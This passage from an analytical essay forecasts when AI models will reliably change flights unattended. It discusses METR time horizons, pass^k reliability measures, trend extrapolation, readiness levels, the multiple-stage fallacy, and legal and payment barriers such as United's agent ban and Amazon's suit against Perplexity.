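Neither version carries over well to errands. With a 50% horizon of 12 hours, Claude Opus 4.6 should complete 98% of 20-minute tasks if the hazard is constant, or 92% if q is 0.6. Yet the best score on the 26 sound airline tasks, which probably take a clerk only minutes each, is 83.1%. The models differ, and the tests differ even more, which is a good reason not to estimate a flight assistant's reliability from a chart about software.

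#### Why the curve cannot settle the question

The hazard can appear to fall over time just because some tasks are harder than others. Suppose half of the tasks in a test are hard, with a half-life of 10 minutes, and half are easy, with a half-life of 10 hours, and the hazard is constant within each task. On 10-minute tasks, the agent succeeds at 50% of the hard ones and 98.9% of the easy ones, for an average of 74.4%. On 20-minute tasks, it succeeds at 25% and 97.7%, for an average of 61.4%. A single constant hazard would predict 74.4% squared, or 55.4%. The actual average is higher because most of the successes on longer tasks come from the easy half.

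Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote, and Zhao proves a general version of it. Whenever METR's curve has a β of 1 or less, exactly the same curve could come from a mixture of tasks with constant hazards or from a mixture in which the hazard rises within every task. Collecting more tasks would not distinguish between the two, because even a perfectly measured curve would fit both.

Running the same task more than once can help show whether the hazard is constant, rising or falling. If an agent completes a task with probability p, it completes it twice in a row with probability p². With a constant hazard, doubling the length of the task has the same effect, so the share of 10-minute tasks that the agent completes twice in a row should equal the share of 20-minute tasks that it completes once. In the example, both are 61.4%. If the hazard rises during a task, the second half of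 a long task is riskier than a fresh attempt at a short one, so the shares match at a length below 20 minutes. If the hazard falls, they match at a length above 20 minutes.

Zhao applied this test to METR's public records of individual runs, which cover 170 tasks in the first release and 228 in the second. No model's match was clearly at more than twice the length in any of the main analyses, so the data give no sign of a falling hazard, though they don't rule one out. For GPT-5 in the first release, the match came at about 1.2 times the length (95% interval 1.1 to 1.4), which suggests a rising hazard.

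Runs that start together might share a fault, such as an outage, and so agree for reasons unrelated to the task. When Zhao compared only runs from different batches, all five leading models in the first release were still clearly below twice the length. In the second release, only three of the five leading models with enough data were. When Zhao kept only the tasks in the second release that METR had timed with real people rather than estimated, the result was not clear for any of the ten leading models.

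The conclusion also depends on assumptions that cannot be checked with the data. These include that repeated runs of a task are independent, that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, and that the success curve has the shape METR uses. The most important assumption is that a two-hour task behaves like a one-hour task that continues, and METR never tests the same task at two lengths. Without this assumption, the result might mean only that long tasks are harder for agents than their length suggests. Zhao's paper is also a new single-author preprint. According to its disclosure, AI assistants did much of the derivation and coding, and Zhao checked the results.

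Experiments that vary the length of one task avoid the problem. In the running-total task, for example, the hazard rose for models that answered without reasoning. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, reports a similar result for agents that follow a chain of links. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in 87% of attempts at eight links and 13% at sixteen. A constant hazard would have given 76% at sixteen. But the models are old and the tasks artificial, and the paper's projections for longer jobs are unreliable. For a success rate of 61% per step, it predicts 42% success over eight steps, while its own formula gives 0.61⁸, or about 2%.

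Whether the hazard rises or falls affects how developers should build an assistant. If it rises because mistakes accumulate, it helps to divide an errand into short stretches and check the result of each one. If it falls, most of the danger is at the start, and checking whether the assistant has understood the request would help more. For predicting success on one kind of errand, it is more useful to know that repeated runs contain information that is lost in an average.

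### Succeeding every time

The standard measure of repeated success is pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task. If pᵢ is the agent's success rate on task i, then

pass^k = the average of pᵢ^k over all tasks.

A similar-looking measure, pass@k, is the probability of at least one success in k attempts, or the average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)^k. It rises with more attempts, while pass^k falls. A high pass@k is useful to a programmer who can run several versions and keep the one that works, but of little use to a traveller who could be charged for each attempt to change a flight.

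The formula shows how agents with nearly the same average, such as Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K3 earlier, can differ so much in repeated success. Suppose two agents both complete 80% of attempts on a set of ten errands:

| | Success on each errand | Average | pass^4 | pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | Always on eight errands, never on two | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Agent B | 80% of the time on all ten | 80% | 41% | 99.8% |

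Agent A is better for unattended use once its owner learns which two errands to avoid, whereas Agent B could fail at any errand, even one it did perfectly last month. But Agent B may be better when failures are harmless and easy to notice, because trying again usually works.

An average therefore gives only a range for pass^k, from the average raised to the power k up to the average itself. To measure pass^k, testers run each task n times and count the successes, c. The estimate for each task is the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. This equals C(c,k)/C(n,k), where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. With four successes in five runs, 6 of the 10 possible pairs contain two successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 60%. Squaring the 80% success rate would give 64%, but this method gives estimates that are too high on average.

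Real agents fall between A and B. GPT-5.2 succeeded in all four attempts on 9.3% of the banking tasks. Its average success rate was 25.5%, so the figure would have been only 0.4% if it were equally likely to succeed on every task. Repeated runs agree even more often on METR's software tasks, where agents look more like A than B. Zhao reports that Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent. Zhao also cites a calculation by Alfredo Agustín Merlet Echavarría that the 50% horizon for succeeding four times out of four is only about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the horizon for a single run.

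An assistant that has completed a regular errand several times will probably succeed again, which is encouraging for the user. A forecaster should therefore not estimate reliability by raising an average success rate to a power, because that would make most agents look less consistent than they are.

### Two years of reliability measurements

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University measured consistency and other aspects of reliability. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on GAIA and the valid airline tasks from τ-bench. They ran each task five times and, where possible, set the models to always choose their most likely output, so differences between runs came from small technical causes such as server load. They also reworded each request in five ways, made tools fail and changed the format of the data. The team used the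 results to calculate twelve measures of four aspects of reliability.

| Quality | Measures | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency (4) | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same actions, take them in the same order and cost the same | Outcomes still vary a good deal; agents choose similar actions but in a different order |
| Robustness (3) | Success when tools fail, formats change or the request has different wording | Most models cope with failing tools and new formats; wording affects some models much more than others |
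| Predictability (3) | Whether the agent's confidence matches its success rate, whether it is higher for successes than for failures, and a combination of the two | Confidence matches success better than it used to; it separates successes from failures better on τ-bench but not on GAIA |
| Safety (2) | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violation is | Fewer violations in newer models, with wrong amounts still the commonest kind, as noted earlier; most violations are of low or moderate severity |

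Over 24 months, reliability improved only slightly overall, while accuracy rose much more. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and almost zero on GAIA, whose open-ended questions leave more ways to go wrong. Large models were often less consistent than small ones, perhaps because they have more ways to approach a task.

The results on wording and confidence matter most for the flight errand. "Move my Friday flight to Saturday" and "I need to fly Saturday, not Friday" are the same request, but an assistant that passes a test with one wording may fail with the other. An assistant also needs to estimate when it is likely to be wrong to decide whether to act or ask. If it reports 80% confidence on every errand and succeeds 80% of the time, its confidence is accurate on average but doesn't help the traveller choose which bookings to check.

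The small overall gain partly reflects how the researchers define consistency. For each task, they calculate (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of the five runs that succeeded. An agent therefore scores 1 if it always succeeds or always fails. If a new model succeeds in three runs out of five on a task that its predecessor never completed, its score on that task drops from 1 to 0.04, although most users would call the new model an improvement. The researchers chose this definition to measure reliability separately from capability, so the small gain does not mean that users have had almost no benefit from two years of progress. Pass^k is a better measure of that benefit because it rises when an agent begins to succeed and rises further when it succeeds every time.

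The study also uses only one scaffold for each benchmark, and two benchmarks are a small sample of what assistants do.

In an appendix, Rabanser and colleagues defend measuring reliability separately against the objection that a capable enough model will also be reliable. They agree that an agent with 100% accuracy would be perfectly consistent, but reply that current agents are far from 100% on realistic tests and that researchers will keep writing harder tests as agents improve. Until agents reach 100%, two with the same accuracy can differ as A and B do, and an agent that does well on a benchmark can still fail when the wording changes.

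The reply is convincing for the field, but less so for a forecast about one errand, because moving a flight by a day stays equally hard as benchmarks get harder. If an assistant's average on that errand reaches 99%, its pass^4 must be at least 96.1%. Enough capability would therefore make the assistant consistent, provided that the test includes the wordings real users choose and the website faults they encounter. At an average of 83.1%, pass^4 could be anywhere from 47.7% to 83.1%, and only repeated runs can show where in that range an assistant falls.

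## Turning component readiness into a date

Scores and success rates describe current assistants. To estimate a date from them, a forecaster can extend a trend in test scores, combine separate forecasts for the components, or look at how long engineers took to build other complicated systems from unfinished parts.

### Extending a trend

The simplest trend forecast plots test scores against release dates and continues the curve, which is also how forecasters use METR's doubling times. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested whether it helps to predict a model's general ability first. The method they used for their forecasts has two steps:

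1. Fit a straight line that predicts the general ability of the best available model from the date.
2. Fit an S-shaped curve that predicts a benchmark score from general ability.

They measured general ability by a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where users see answers from two models and choose the better one. The Elo system, best known from chess, turns these choices into ratings. A model gains more points for beating a strong opponent than for beating a weak one.

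Two models from the study illustrate the arithmetic. GPT-3.5, which the study dates to March 2022, had a rating of 1106 and completed 5% of SWE-bench Verified, the bug-fixing benchmark. OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, had a rating of 1335 and completed 34.2%. The rating rose by about 83 points a year, and at that rate it would reach about 1421 in January 2026. On an S-curve of this kind, each extra point multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by the same amount. The odds rose from 0.053 to 0.52 over 229 points, so another 86 points would raise them to about 1.23, a success rate of 55%. Pimpale and colleagues got 54% using all their data.

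They also ran a backtest, which tests a method on past outcomes that were not used to fit it. They sorted 38 models by release date into four groups, fitted the curves to the oldest group and predicted the second group's scores, then fitted them to the oldest two groups and predicted the third's, and so on. They compared six methods, counting only the errors for models that set a new best score. The table gives each method's root-mean-square error, an average that gives extra weight to large errors, in percentage points.

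| Measure of general ability | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Chatbot Arena rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| First principal component of other benchmarks | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The principal component gave the smallest error, but Pimpale and colleagues chose the rating for their forecasts because nearly every leading model has one. Developers rarely publish results on the same full set of benchmarks, and most no longer disclose how much computing they use for training.

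An error of 9.5 points is good, but the backtest was easier than the real forecasts. It used tests of knowledge, reasoning and following instructions, not agent tasks. Some of its test periods lasted only two months, while the forecasts, published in February 2025, extended almost a year ahead.

| Benchmark | January 2026, simple scaffold | January 2026, best public scaffolds | Date of a high score (95% interval) |
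|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing bugs | 54% | 87% | 90% in March 2026 (October 2025 to September 2027) |
| Cybench: cybersecurity | 55% | 66% | 90% in December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029) |
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research | 0.73 | No forecast | 1.0, the expert level, in December 2026 (August 2025 to May 2033) |

The dates for SWE-bench Verified and Cybench assume the best public scaffolds. The researchers' own scaffold had only two command-line tools and a file editor, and it stopped after 50 messages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with this scaffold and 62.2% with the best public one. The forecast date for a 90% score is March 2026 with the best public scaffold and January 2028 with the researchers' own, so a trend forecast that doesn't name a scaffold could be off by almost two years for that reason alone.

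How to score the forecasts depends on which results they refer to. The 87% and 66% refer to the best published results, so they can be scored from a leaderboard. The 54% and 55% refer to the simple scaffold, so scoring them requires running the leading models of January 2026 in that same scaffold. A high leaderboard score that month would not show that these two forecasts were too low, because it could come from a better scaffold.

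Pimpale and colleagues thought their forecasts were more likely to be too low than too high. Most of their data came from models that had improved through larger training runs, and o1 had only just shown how much a model could gain by reasoning for longer before it answers. Rating is also a weak predictor of score. In the same scaffold, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (rated 1284) completed 33.1% of SWE-bench Verified, while GPT-4o (rated 1285) completed 20.6%. People's preferences in chat are only a rough guide to how well a model fixes software, so a model trained mainly for agent work could exceed the forecast without a higher rating.

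The curves for SWE-bench Verified and Cybench assume that a perfect score is possible, so faulty tasks, like those in the original airline part of τ-bench, could cause an error in the other direction. The forecasts of 87% and 90% are the most vulnerable to this.

To apply the method to the flight errand, a forecaster would need assistant benchmark results for about a dozen models, released over several years and tested in the same scaffold. If general ability rises steadily, going from 90% to 98.8% takes as long as going from 50% to 90%, because the S-curve flattens near the top.

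### Waiting for the slowest component

Few tests of whole assistants have results going back several years. Without them, a forecaster can estimate when each component will be ready and combine the estimates. The assistant has to wait for its slowest component, so if T₁ to T₄ are the dates when the four components become ready, the date for the whole is

T = max(T₁, T₂, T₃, T₄).

The probability that the assistant's components are ready by a given date is therefore the probability that all four are ready by then. Suppose a forecaster gives these probabilities that each component will be good enough for unattended flight changes by the end of 2027. (All the probabilities for the flight assistant in this section are illustrative.)

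| Component | Probability of being ready by the end of 2027 |
|---|---|
| Retrieval | 0.98 |
| Understanding | 0.85 |
| Action | 0.70 |
| Transactions | 0.60 |

If the four components are independent, the probability that all are ready is 0.98 × 0.85 × 0.70 × 0.60, or 0.35. The whole set probably won't be ready, even though each component on its own probably will be. Four independent and equally likely components would each need a probability of 0.84 for the set to have an even chance.

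The multiplication is the same as for the steps of an errand, but it uses beliefs about dates instead of success rates. An assistant whose components are all "ready" can still fail some errands.

Without independence, the probability that all four components are ready can be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.60. It can't exceed 0.60 because that is the probability for transactions alone. It is lowest if no two components are ever late together, since the probability that something is missing is then 0.02 + 0.15 + 0.30 + 0.40 = 0.87. The forecaster therefore has to decide how the components are related.

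#### Shared causes

The components of an assistant often use the same language model, so a better model can bring several of them forward at once. One way to allow for this is to make separate estimates for fast and slow progress. Suppose the two are equally likely:

| Component | If progress is fast | If progress is slow | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Understanding | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
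| Action | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| Transactions | 0.88 | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| All four | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.45 |

The averages for the components are the same as before, but the probability that all four are ready rises from 0.35 to 0.45 because delays now tend to happen together. It would fall below 0.35 only if progress on one component made another less likely to be ready, as could happen if a company moved engineers from payments to screen control.

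#### Substitute routes

A component may also have more than one way to become ready. An assistant could pay by entering card details on the airline's website or using a payment tool the airline provides. If these methods have a 0.50 and 0.20 probability of working and are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.50 × 0.80), or 0.60. It could be as low as 0.50 if the payment tool works only when the website does, or as high as 0.70 if the two methods never both work.

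Sometimes the user can take over a component. If the traveller pays for the flight herself, the assistant needs only retrieval, understanding and action, and the probability, assuming independence, rises from 0.35 to 0.58. But the forecast is then for a different event, because the traveller has to be available to pay.

### Allowing time to put the parts together

The integration lag is the time between the last component becoming good enough and the assistant working for users. In that time, developers have to connect the component to the others, test the whole assistant and fix the faults that appear only when the parts work together.

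Suppose the probability that all the components are ready is 0.10 by the end of 2026, 0.35 by the end of 2027 and 0.65 by the end of 2028. The lag is zero, one or two years with probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. For the assistant to be practical by the end of 2028, a longer lag requires the components to be ready earlier:

| Lag | Probability of this lag | Components needed by | Probability they are ready | Product |
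|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | End of 2028 | 0.65 | 0.130 |
| One year | 0.5 | End of 2027 | 0.35 | 0.175 |
| Two years | 0.3 | End of 2026 | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| **Total** | | | | **0.335** |

In general, if F(t) is the probability that all components are ready by time t,

P(practical by t) = the sum over k of P(lag = k) × F(t − k).

The lag cuts the probability for the end of 2028 from 0.65 to 0.335. If the components have a 0.80 chance of being ready by the end of 2029, the assistant has a 0.59 chance of being practical by then. Linear interpolation between the year-end figures puts the median in the middle of 2028 for the components and in about August 2029 for the assistant.

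The formula assumes that the lag is the same regardless of when each component becomes ready. That may be wrong, because developers start integrating before every component is ready. If payments are ready three years after everything else, engineers will have had those years to connect the other parts, and the remaining lag could be short. Forecasters can also count the lag twice if they judge a component ready only when it works inside a complete assistant, because their estimate then already includes much of the integration work. Delays caused by airlines, banks and regulators need their own estimate.

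### Technology readiness levels

Aerospace engineers have long needed to predict when a system will be finished if some of its parts are more mature than others. NASA introduced technology readiness levels in the 1980s to describe how mature a technology is. At level 1, researchers have reported the basic principles. A component works in a laboratory at level 4 and in a relevant environment at level 5. Level 6 requires a prototype of a system or subsystem in a relevant environment, level 7 requires a system prototype in space, and level 9 requires a successful mission.

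Unlike a benchmark score, a readiness level reflects how realistic the successful test was. An agent that scores 95.3% in a simulated telecom company might still be at level 4 or 5, because it has never dealt with a real customer. An assistant that changed one real flight in a trial would be at a higher level, even though one success is little evidence of how often it would succeed. A forecaster should therefore record both the level and the benchmark score.

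#### Combining levels into one score

Technology readiness levels rate components one at a time. In 2006, Brian Sauser and colleagues proposed a system readiness level that combines these ratings with integration readiness levels, which rate the connections between components. Kujawski (2010), in *The trouble with the System Readiness Level (SRL) index*, uses a small example to show what is wrong with the calculation. The example has three components at technology readiness levels 9, 6 and 6, which here can stand for retrieval, action and payment. The connection between retrieval and action is at integration readiness level 1, the connection between action and payment is at level 7, and retrieval and payment are not connected.

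1. Divide every level by 9. Retrieval becomes 1.00, action and payment become 0.67, and the two connections become 0.11 and 0.78.
2. Score each component. Take its own value, add the value of each component it connects to multiplied by the value of that connection, and divide by the number of terms. Retrieval scores (1.00 + 0.11 × 0.67)/2, or 0.54. Action scores (0.67 + 0.11 × 1.00 + 0.78 × 0.67)/3, or 0.43. Payment scores (0.67 + 0.78 × 0.67)/2, or 0.59.
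3. Average the three scores, which gives a system readiness level of 0.52.

Adding a perfect connection between retrieval and payment raises the payment score to 0.73, which is higher than the 0.67 for payment on its own, and raises the system score to 0.58. But the connection between retrieval and action is still at level 1, so the assistant can't reliably pass the flight it has found to the software that books it.

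Kujawski's main objection is that readiness levels are ordinal, meaning they rank stages but don't measure the distance between them. Going from level 8 to level 9 may take ten times as much work as going from 4 to 5, or half as much. Multiplying levels can therefore give results that depend on how the stages are numbered. Suppose one assistant has parts at levels 4 and 9, and another has parts at levels 6 and 7. The products are 36 and 42, so the second looks more advanced. If NASA had called its top level 12 instead of 9, the order would be the same, but the first assistant would lead with 48. Kujawski repeats the objection in *Analysis and Critique of the System Readiness Level* (2013) and calls these operations on ordinal data meaningless.

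Sauser disagreed in an email that appears in Kujawski's 2010 slides, writing that he could present counterarguments and that the measure was working well for the managers who used it. Managers may well have found it useful to examine every connection, but that doesn't justify the multiplication.

Kujawski suggests reporting the lowest technology level and the lowest integration level separately. In the example, these are 6 and 1, which shows the bad connection. This is close to waiting for the slowest component, except that it includes the connections. But Kujawski points out that this method doesn't estimate the time or money needed to reach the next stage.

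#### How late projects finish

A forecaster can use records of past projects to estimate how long a new one will take. Dubos, Saleh and Braun (2007), in *Technology Readiness Level, Schedule Risk and Slippage in Spacecraft Design*, compared the planned and actual durations of 28 NASA programs. They calculated each program's readiness level at its start by averaging the levels of its components, weighting expensive ones more heavily, and rounding down. The last column of the table applies the average overruns they found to a 12-month plan.

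| Readiness level at the start | Average overrun | A 12-month plan would take |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 78% | 21.4 months |
| 5 | 57% | 18.8 months |
| 6 | 20% | 14.4 months |
| 7 | 19% | 14.3 months |
| 8 | 7% | 12.8 months |

Programs that started with less mature technology ran later on average, and their delays varied more. At each maturity level, the largest overrun was roughly two and a half times the average, while at least one program finished almost on time. Dubos and colleagues fitted a curve to the averages, which gives an overrun of about 29% at level 6. Under their assumptions, a program starting at that level would need to add 43% to its schedule for an 80% chance of finishing within the extended schedule, and 56% for a 95% chance. A 12-month plan would become about 17 or 19 months.

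These margins are rough. With 28 programs and five levels, each level has about six programs, and Dubos and colleagues acknowledge that they had too little data to check their assumption that overruns follow a bell curve. Some of the original plans may already have included extra time. The average overruns also cover only finished programs, so they leave out the possibility that a project never finishes. Kujawski's objection also applies to averaging ordinal levels by cost, although here those averages only sort programs into groups, and the overruns are real measurements.

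Unlike spacecraft engineers, software developers can release an assistant, watch it fail and repair it the next day, which should shorten the lag. The most useful finding for a forecaster is that immature parts make a schedule longer and less certain. If two forecasters both expect integration to take a year, the one who has tested the components only in simulated companies should put more probability on two or three years than the one who has tested them on real bookings.

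### When splitting a forecast helps

Estimating four components may work better than guessing one date for the whole assistant, but experiments suggest that this depends on the problem. In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) asked 280 people to estimate ten quantities, such as the number of car accidents in the United States each year. Some estimated the quantity directly, while others estimated parts of it that were easy to multiply into an answer. The researchers measured error as a ratio, so an estimate ten times too high or too low had an error of 10.

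| Quantity | Error of direct estimates | Error after splitting |
|---|---|---|
| Car accidents per year | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Bushels of wheat produced in the world per year | 45.7 | 6.9 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| Number of US presidents | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Argentine immigrants per year | 4.9 | 46.8 |

Splitting helped with five of the six quantities in the millions or billions, and the median error ratio for those six fell from about 27 to about 8. (MacGregor and Armstrong describe this as roughly a 20-fold improvement, but they got that figure by subtracting one ratio from the other.) Splitting made the estimates worse for three of the four smaller quantities. People disagreed as much about the parts of the immigration estimate as about the total, so splitting it only added errors.

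MacGregor and Armstrong list three conditions for successfully estimating a total from its parts. The total should be hard to estimate directly, the parts should be easier to estimate, and the errors in the parts should not all go in the same direction. Multiplying two parts that are each 20% too high gives a total that is 44% too high.

A forecast about assistants meets these conditions only in part. The total is hard to estimate, and a specialist may know much more about web search than about whole assistants. But a probability must lie between 0 and 1, so an estimate of it can't be wrong in the same way as a guess about billions of bushels. The errors are also likely to go in the same direction, since someone who is too optimistic about language models will be too optimistic about every component that uses one. If the estimates for understanding, action and transactions should each be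 a tenth lower, the combined probability falls from 0.35 to 0.26, assuming the components are independent.

Splitting the forecast also makes it easier to correct, though the experiments didn't measure this advantage. If a bank announces that it accepts payments from assistants, the forecaster knows which number to change. The split also shows which disagreements matter. Two people who give 0.97 and 0.99 for retrieval can ignore the difference, but if they give 0.40 and 0.80 for transactions, they should discuss why.

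### The multiple-stage fallacy

The best-known warning against this kind of calculation came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on reasoning and artificial intelligence. The statistician Nate Silver had put Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination at 2%. Van Gelder (2016) explains in *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* that Silver reasoned Trump had to pass through six stages and had a 50% chance at each. Multiplying six probabilities of 0.5 gives 1.6%.

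Yudkowsky objected that each probability should assume Trump had already passed the earlier stages. A candidate who has survived five stages is probably stronger than he first looked, so his chance at the sixth should be well above 50%. *Multiple stage fallacy* reports that in late March, when Trump had passed four stages, Silver's method would have given him a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets gave him 75%. The original low figure may still have been reasonable, since Trump's success surprised many people. The clearer mistake was expecting his chances at the last two stages to be no better after he had passed the first four.

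The flight assistant has the same problem. In the example with fast and slow progress, transactions have a 0.60 chance of being ready by the end of 2027. But if the other three components are ready, progress has probably been fast, and the chance for transactions rises to 0.73. Similarly, the chance for action rises from 0.70 to 0.74 if retrieval and understanding are ready. The correct product is 0.98 × 0.85 × 0.74 × 0.73 = 0.45, the same as averaging the two cases. Multiplying the original four numbers gives only 0.35 because it ignores that each component is more likely to be ready if the others are.

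Yudkowsky also thinks this is hard to correct. In *The multiple stage fallacy*, he writes that even people who know they should use conditional probabilities don't adjust them far enough when they only imagine the earlier successes.

*Multiple stage fallacy* quotes Yudkowsky's argument that anyone can make an event look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages, because people tend to choose moderate probabilities for each stage and are reluctant to give ones close to 1. If a forecaster splits the arrival of a flight assistant into ten requirements and gives each 80%, the result is 11%. To reach 50%, the requirements would have to average about 93% each, which may feel overconfident even when it is right. Yudkowsky advises avoiding this style of reasoning altogether.

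That goes too far, because it can't be a fallacy to apply a theorem correctly. The probability of several events is the probability of the first, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. The mistakes are using unconditional probabilities, avoiding high probabilities, and treating a stage as necessary when there is a way around it. A forecaster can check for all three. People can also make the opposite mistake. Van Gelder connects Yudkowsky's argument with the claim that people often fail to multiply the probabilities in a chain of independent events, and so overestimate the probability of the whole chain.

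*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* warns that a long list of ways something could happen can make it look too likely, the reverse of the error that a long list of obstacles can cause. Suppose a forecaster thinks of ten ways an assistant might become able to pay and gives each a 10% chance. If they are independent, the chance that at least one works is 65%. But if all ten depend on banks accepting payments made by software, they may succeed or fail together, and the chance could be as low as 10%.

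### A checklist for setting a date

1. Name the milestone, the errand, the required success rate and whether the user will confirm actions. "Dependable, unattended, 95.2% of flight changes" is specific enough.

2. Before doing any calculation, write down a direct guess for the whole assistant. Afterwards it is hard to make one that the calculation has not influenced.

3. For each component, record the best relevant score, the scaffold and how realistic the test was. Do the same for the connections between components, and note the weakest.

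4. If a test has several years of results in one scaffold, fit a trend. Hide the most recent results first and predict them from at least as far back as the forecast will look ahead. A method that works over two months may fail over two years.

5. Give each component a probability for at least three dates. Leave some probability for the chance that it is never good enough.

6. Look for other ways to do each component's job, including leaving it to the user. Ask what could make all of them fail together.

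7. Put the components in order and estimate each one on the assumption that the earlier ones are ready. Check that the result lies between the lowest and highest possible values, and compare it with the figure for independent components. If it is lower than that figure, there should be a reason why progress on one component would hold back another.

8. Spread the integration lag over several lengths, with more weight on long lags if the tests were artificial. Leave out any work that the component estimates already include.

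9. Compare the result with the direct guess. If one is 10% and the other 50%, find the input that causes most of the difference and look for better evidence about it.

10. Save every input with the final date. If the forecast turns out wrong, the record will show whether a component was late, the lag was longer than expected or the components were less closely related than they seemed.

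## Conditions outside the model that delay use

Even a flawless assistant would depend on deployment gates, the conditions outside the model's competence that must hold before people can use it. In late 2026, for example, United Airlines forbids software from doing the flight errand, however well it performs.

### Getting into the airline's website

On November 11, 2026, United barred AI agents it has not authorised from its website and app. Travel Noire's *United Airlines Bans Unauthorized AI Agents From Booking Flights* reports that the new passenger contract forbids these agents to make, modify or service tickets, even when the traveller supervises. United says it will cancel such bookings without notice. An assistant could therefore complete all ten steps and confirm the new flight in the airline's records, and United could still cancel it a day later. United allows agents with written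 permission, but Search Engine Journal's *United Requires Permission For AI Agents, Keeps Search Indexing Open* reports that the airline does not yet work with any outside agent.

A better model would address only some of United's objections. It would make fewer unintended purchases, which United lists among the risks. But United also objects to customers sharing their login details, and its chief executive, Scott Kirby, said he did not want "another middleman". In CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers*, the aviation analyst Henry Harteveldt adds that agents run a lot of flight searches, which cost airlines money. A more capable assistant would be a more powerful middleman and could search more often, so these last two objections may grow.

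Other airlines are more open. Southwest has let ChatGPT users search its flights since October 6, though they still pay on Southwest's website, and Delta and American have made some allowances for AI-assisted transactions. But a traveller can choose an airline that allows her assistant only when she buys a new ticket. To change a ticket, she has to deal with the airline she already booked, which makes the flight errand harder than ordinary shopping in this respect.

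The main court case concerns Comet, a browser from Perplexity with an assistant that can log in to a user's Amazon account and place orders. Amazon had told Perplexity that its agents were not welcome. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to label the assistant, which would have let Amazon recognise and block it. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the federal anti-hacking law and its Californian counterpart. In March 2026, a district court temporarily barred the assistant from Amazon. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the judge thought Perplexity needed Amazon's permission even if the account holder had agreed.

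On August 4, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted the ban. Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent* explains the reasoning. The assistant works inside the user's browser, sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on where to go next. Because Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's, the court held that the user, not Perplexity, "accesses" Amazon. It limited the decision to the facts before it. In September the court rejected another attempt by Amazon to restore the ban (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). A judge has since narrowed Amazon's amended suit but let its claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 2026).

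Despite Perplexity's success on appeal, websites can still block agents through their terms of use and technical measures. Amazon used both against Muse, a personal agent that Meta launched on September 8. Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service, and on September 20 Amazon began showing Muse users pop-ups to warn them that they were breaking its terms, according to The Business Times' *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI agent from its retail site* (2026). Amazon responded to Muse within 12 days, while its lawsuit against Perplexity has lasted more than a year. Muse runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer. If Meta operates that machine, the argument that succeeded for Perplexity may not protect Meta.

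### Proving that the user agreed to pay

When a person shops online, the bank and the shop usually assume that whoever entered the card details is the cardholder. When an agent shops for someone, they need evidence that the agent is genuine and that the user agreed to the purchase. In September 2025, Google published a scheme for this, the Agent Payments Protocol, and OpenAI and the payments company Stripe released the Agentic Commerce Protocol. ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched in November 2026 with American Express, Mastercard and Visa, uses the card networks' approach.

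| Scheme | How the user consents | What the seller receives | Payment while the user is away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Signs a digital "mandate" for an exact basket, or for limits set in advance | Evidence of the signed mandate | Part of the design |
| OpenAI with Stripe | Confirms the order in the chat | A payment token limited to that seller, an amount and a period | Not in OpenAI's first product |
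| Card networks, through ChatGPT Wallet | Reviews the items, total and card, then passes a face, fingerprint or similar check | A substitute card number | Planned |

The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments* says each approval in the wallet creates a record of what the user authorised. OpenAI expects users eventually to approve purchases in advance within limits on spending, category or time. Until then, the wallet permits only supervised use, since the traveller has to be present for every payment. Even limits set in advance would prevent only some mistakes. With a $200 cap, the assistant could not overspend, but it could still buy a seat on the wrong Saturday.

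The seller's systems also have to accept the agent's purchase. Help Net Security's *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (2026) notes that the substitute numbers work with existing checkouts, but that fraud software may still reject the purchase. OpenAI asks websites to recognise Web Bot Auth, a method for agents to sign their requests so that the site can verify who sent them. An airline could use these signatures either to admit verified agents or to block them.

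### Instant Checkout, from launch to replacement

OpenAI's first attempt at payments shows that the model may cause little of the delay. In September 2025 it launched Instant Checkout, which let Americans buy from Etsy sellers without leaving ChatGPT. MEXC News' *OpenAI now allows ChatGPT users purchase items on the chat interface* reports that the feature was open to free users and subscribers, and that more than a million Shopify merchants were due to join later. Albu's *Walmart drops OpenAI checkout and deploys Sparky on AI platforms* (2026) reports that Walmart added about 200,000 products in November.

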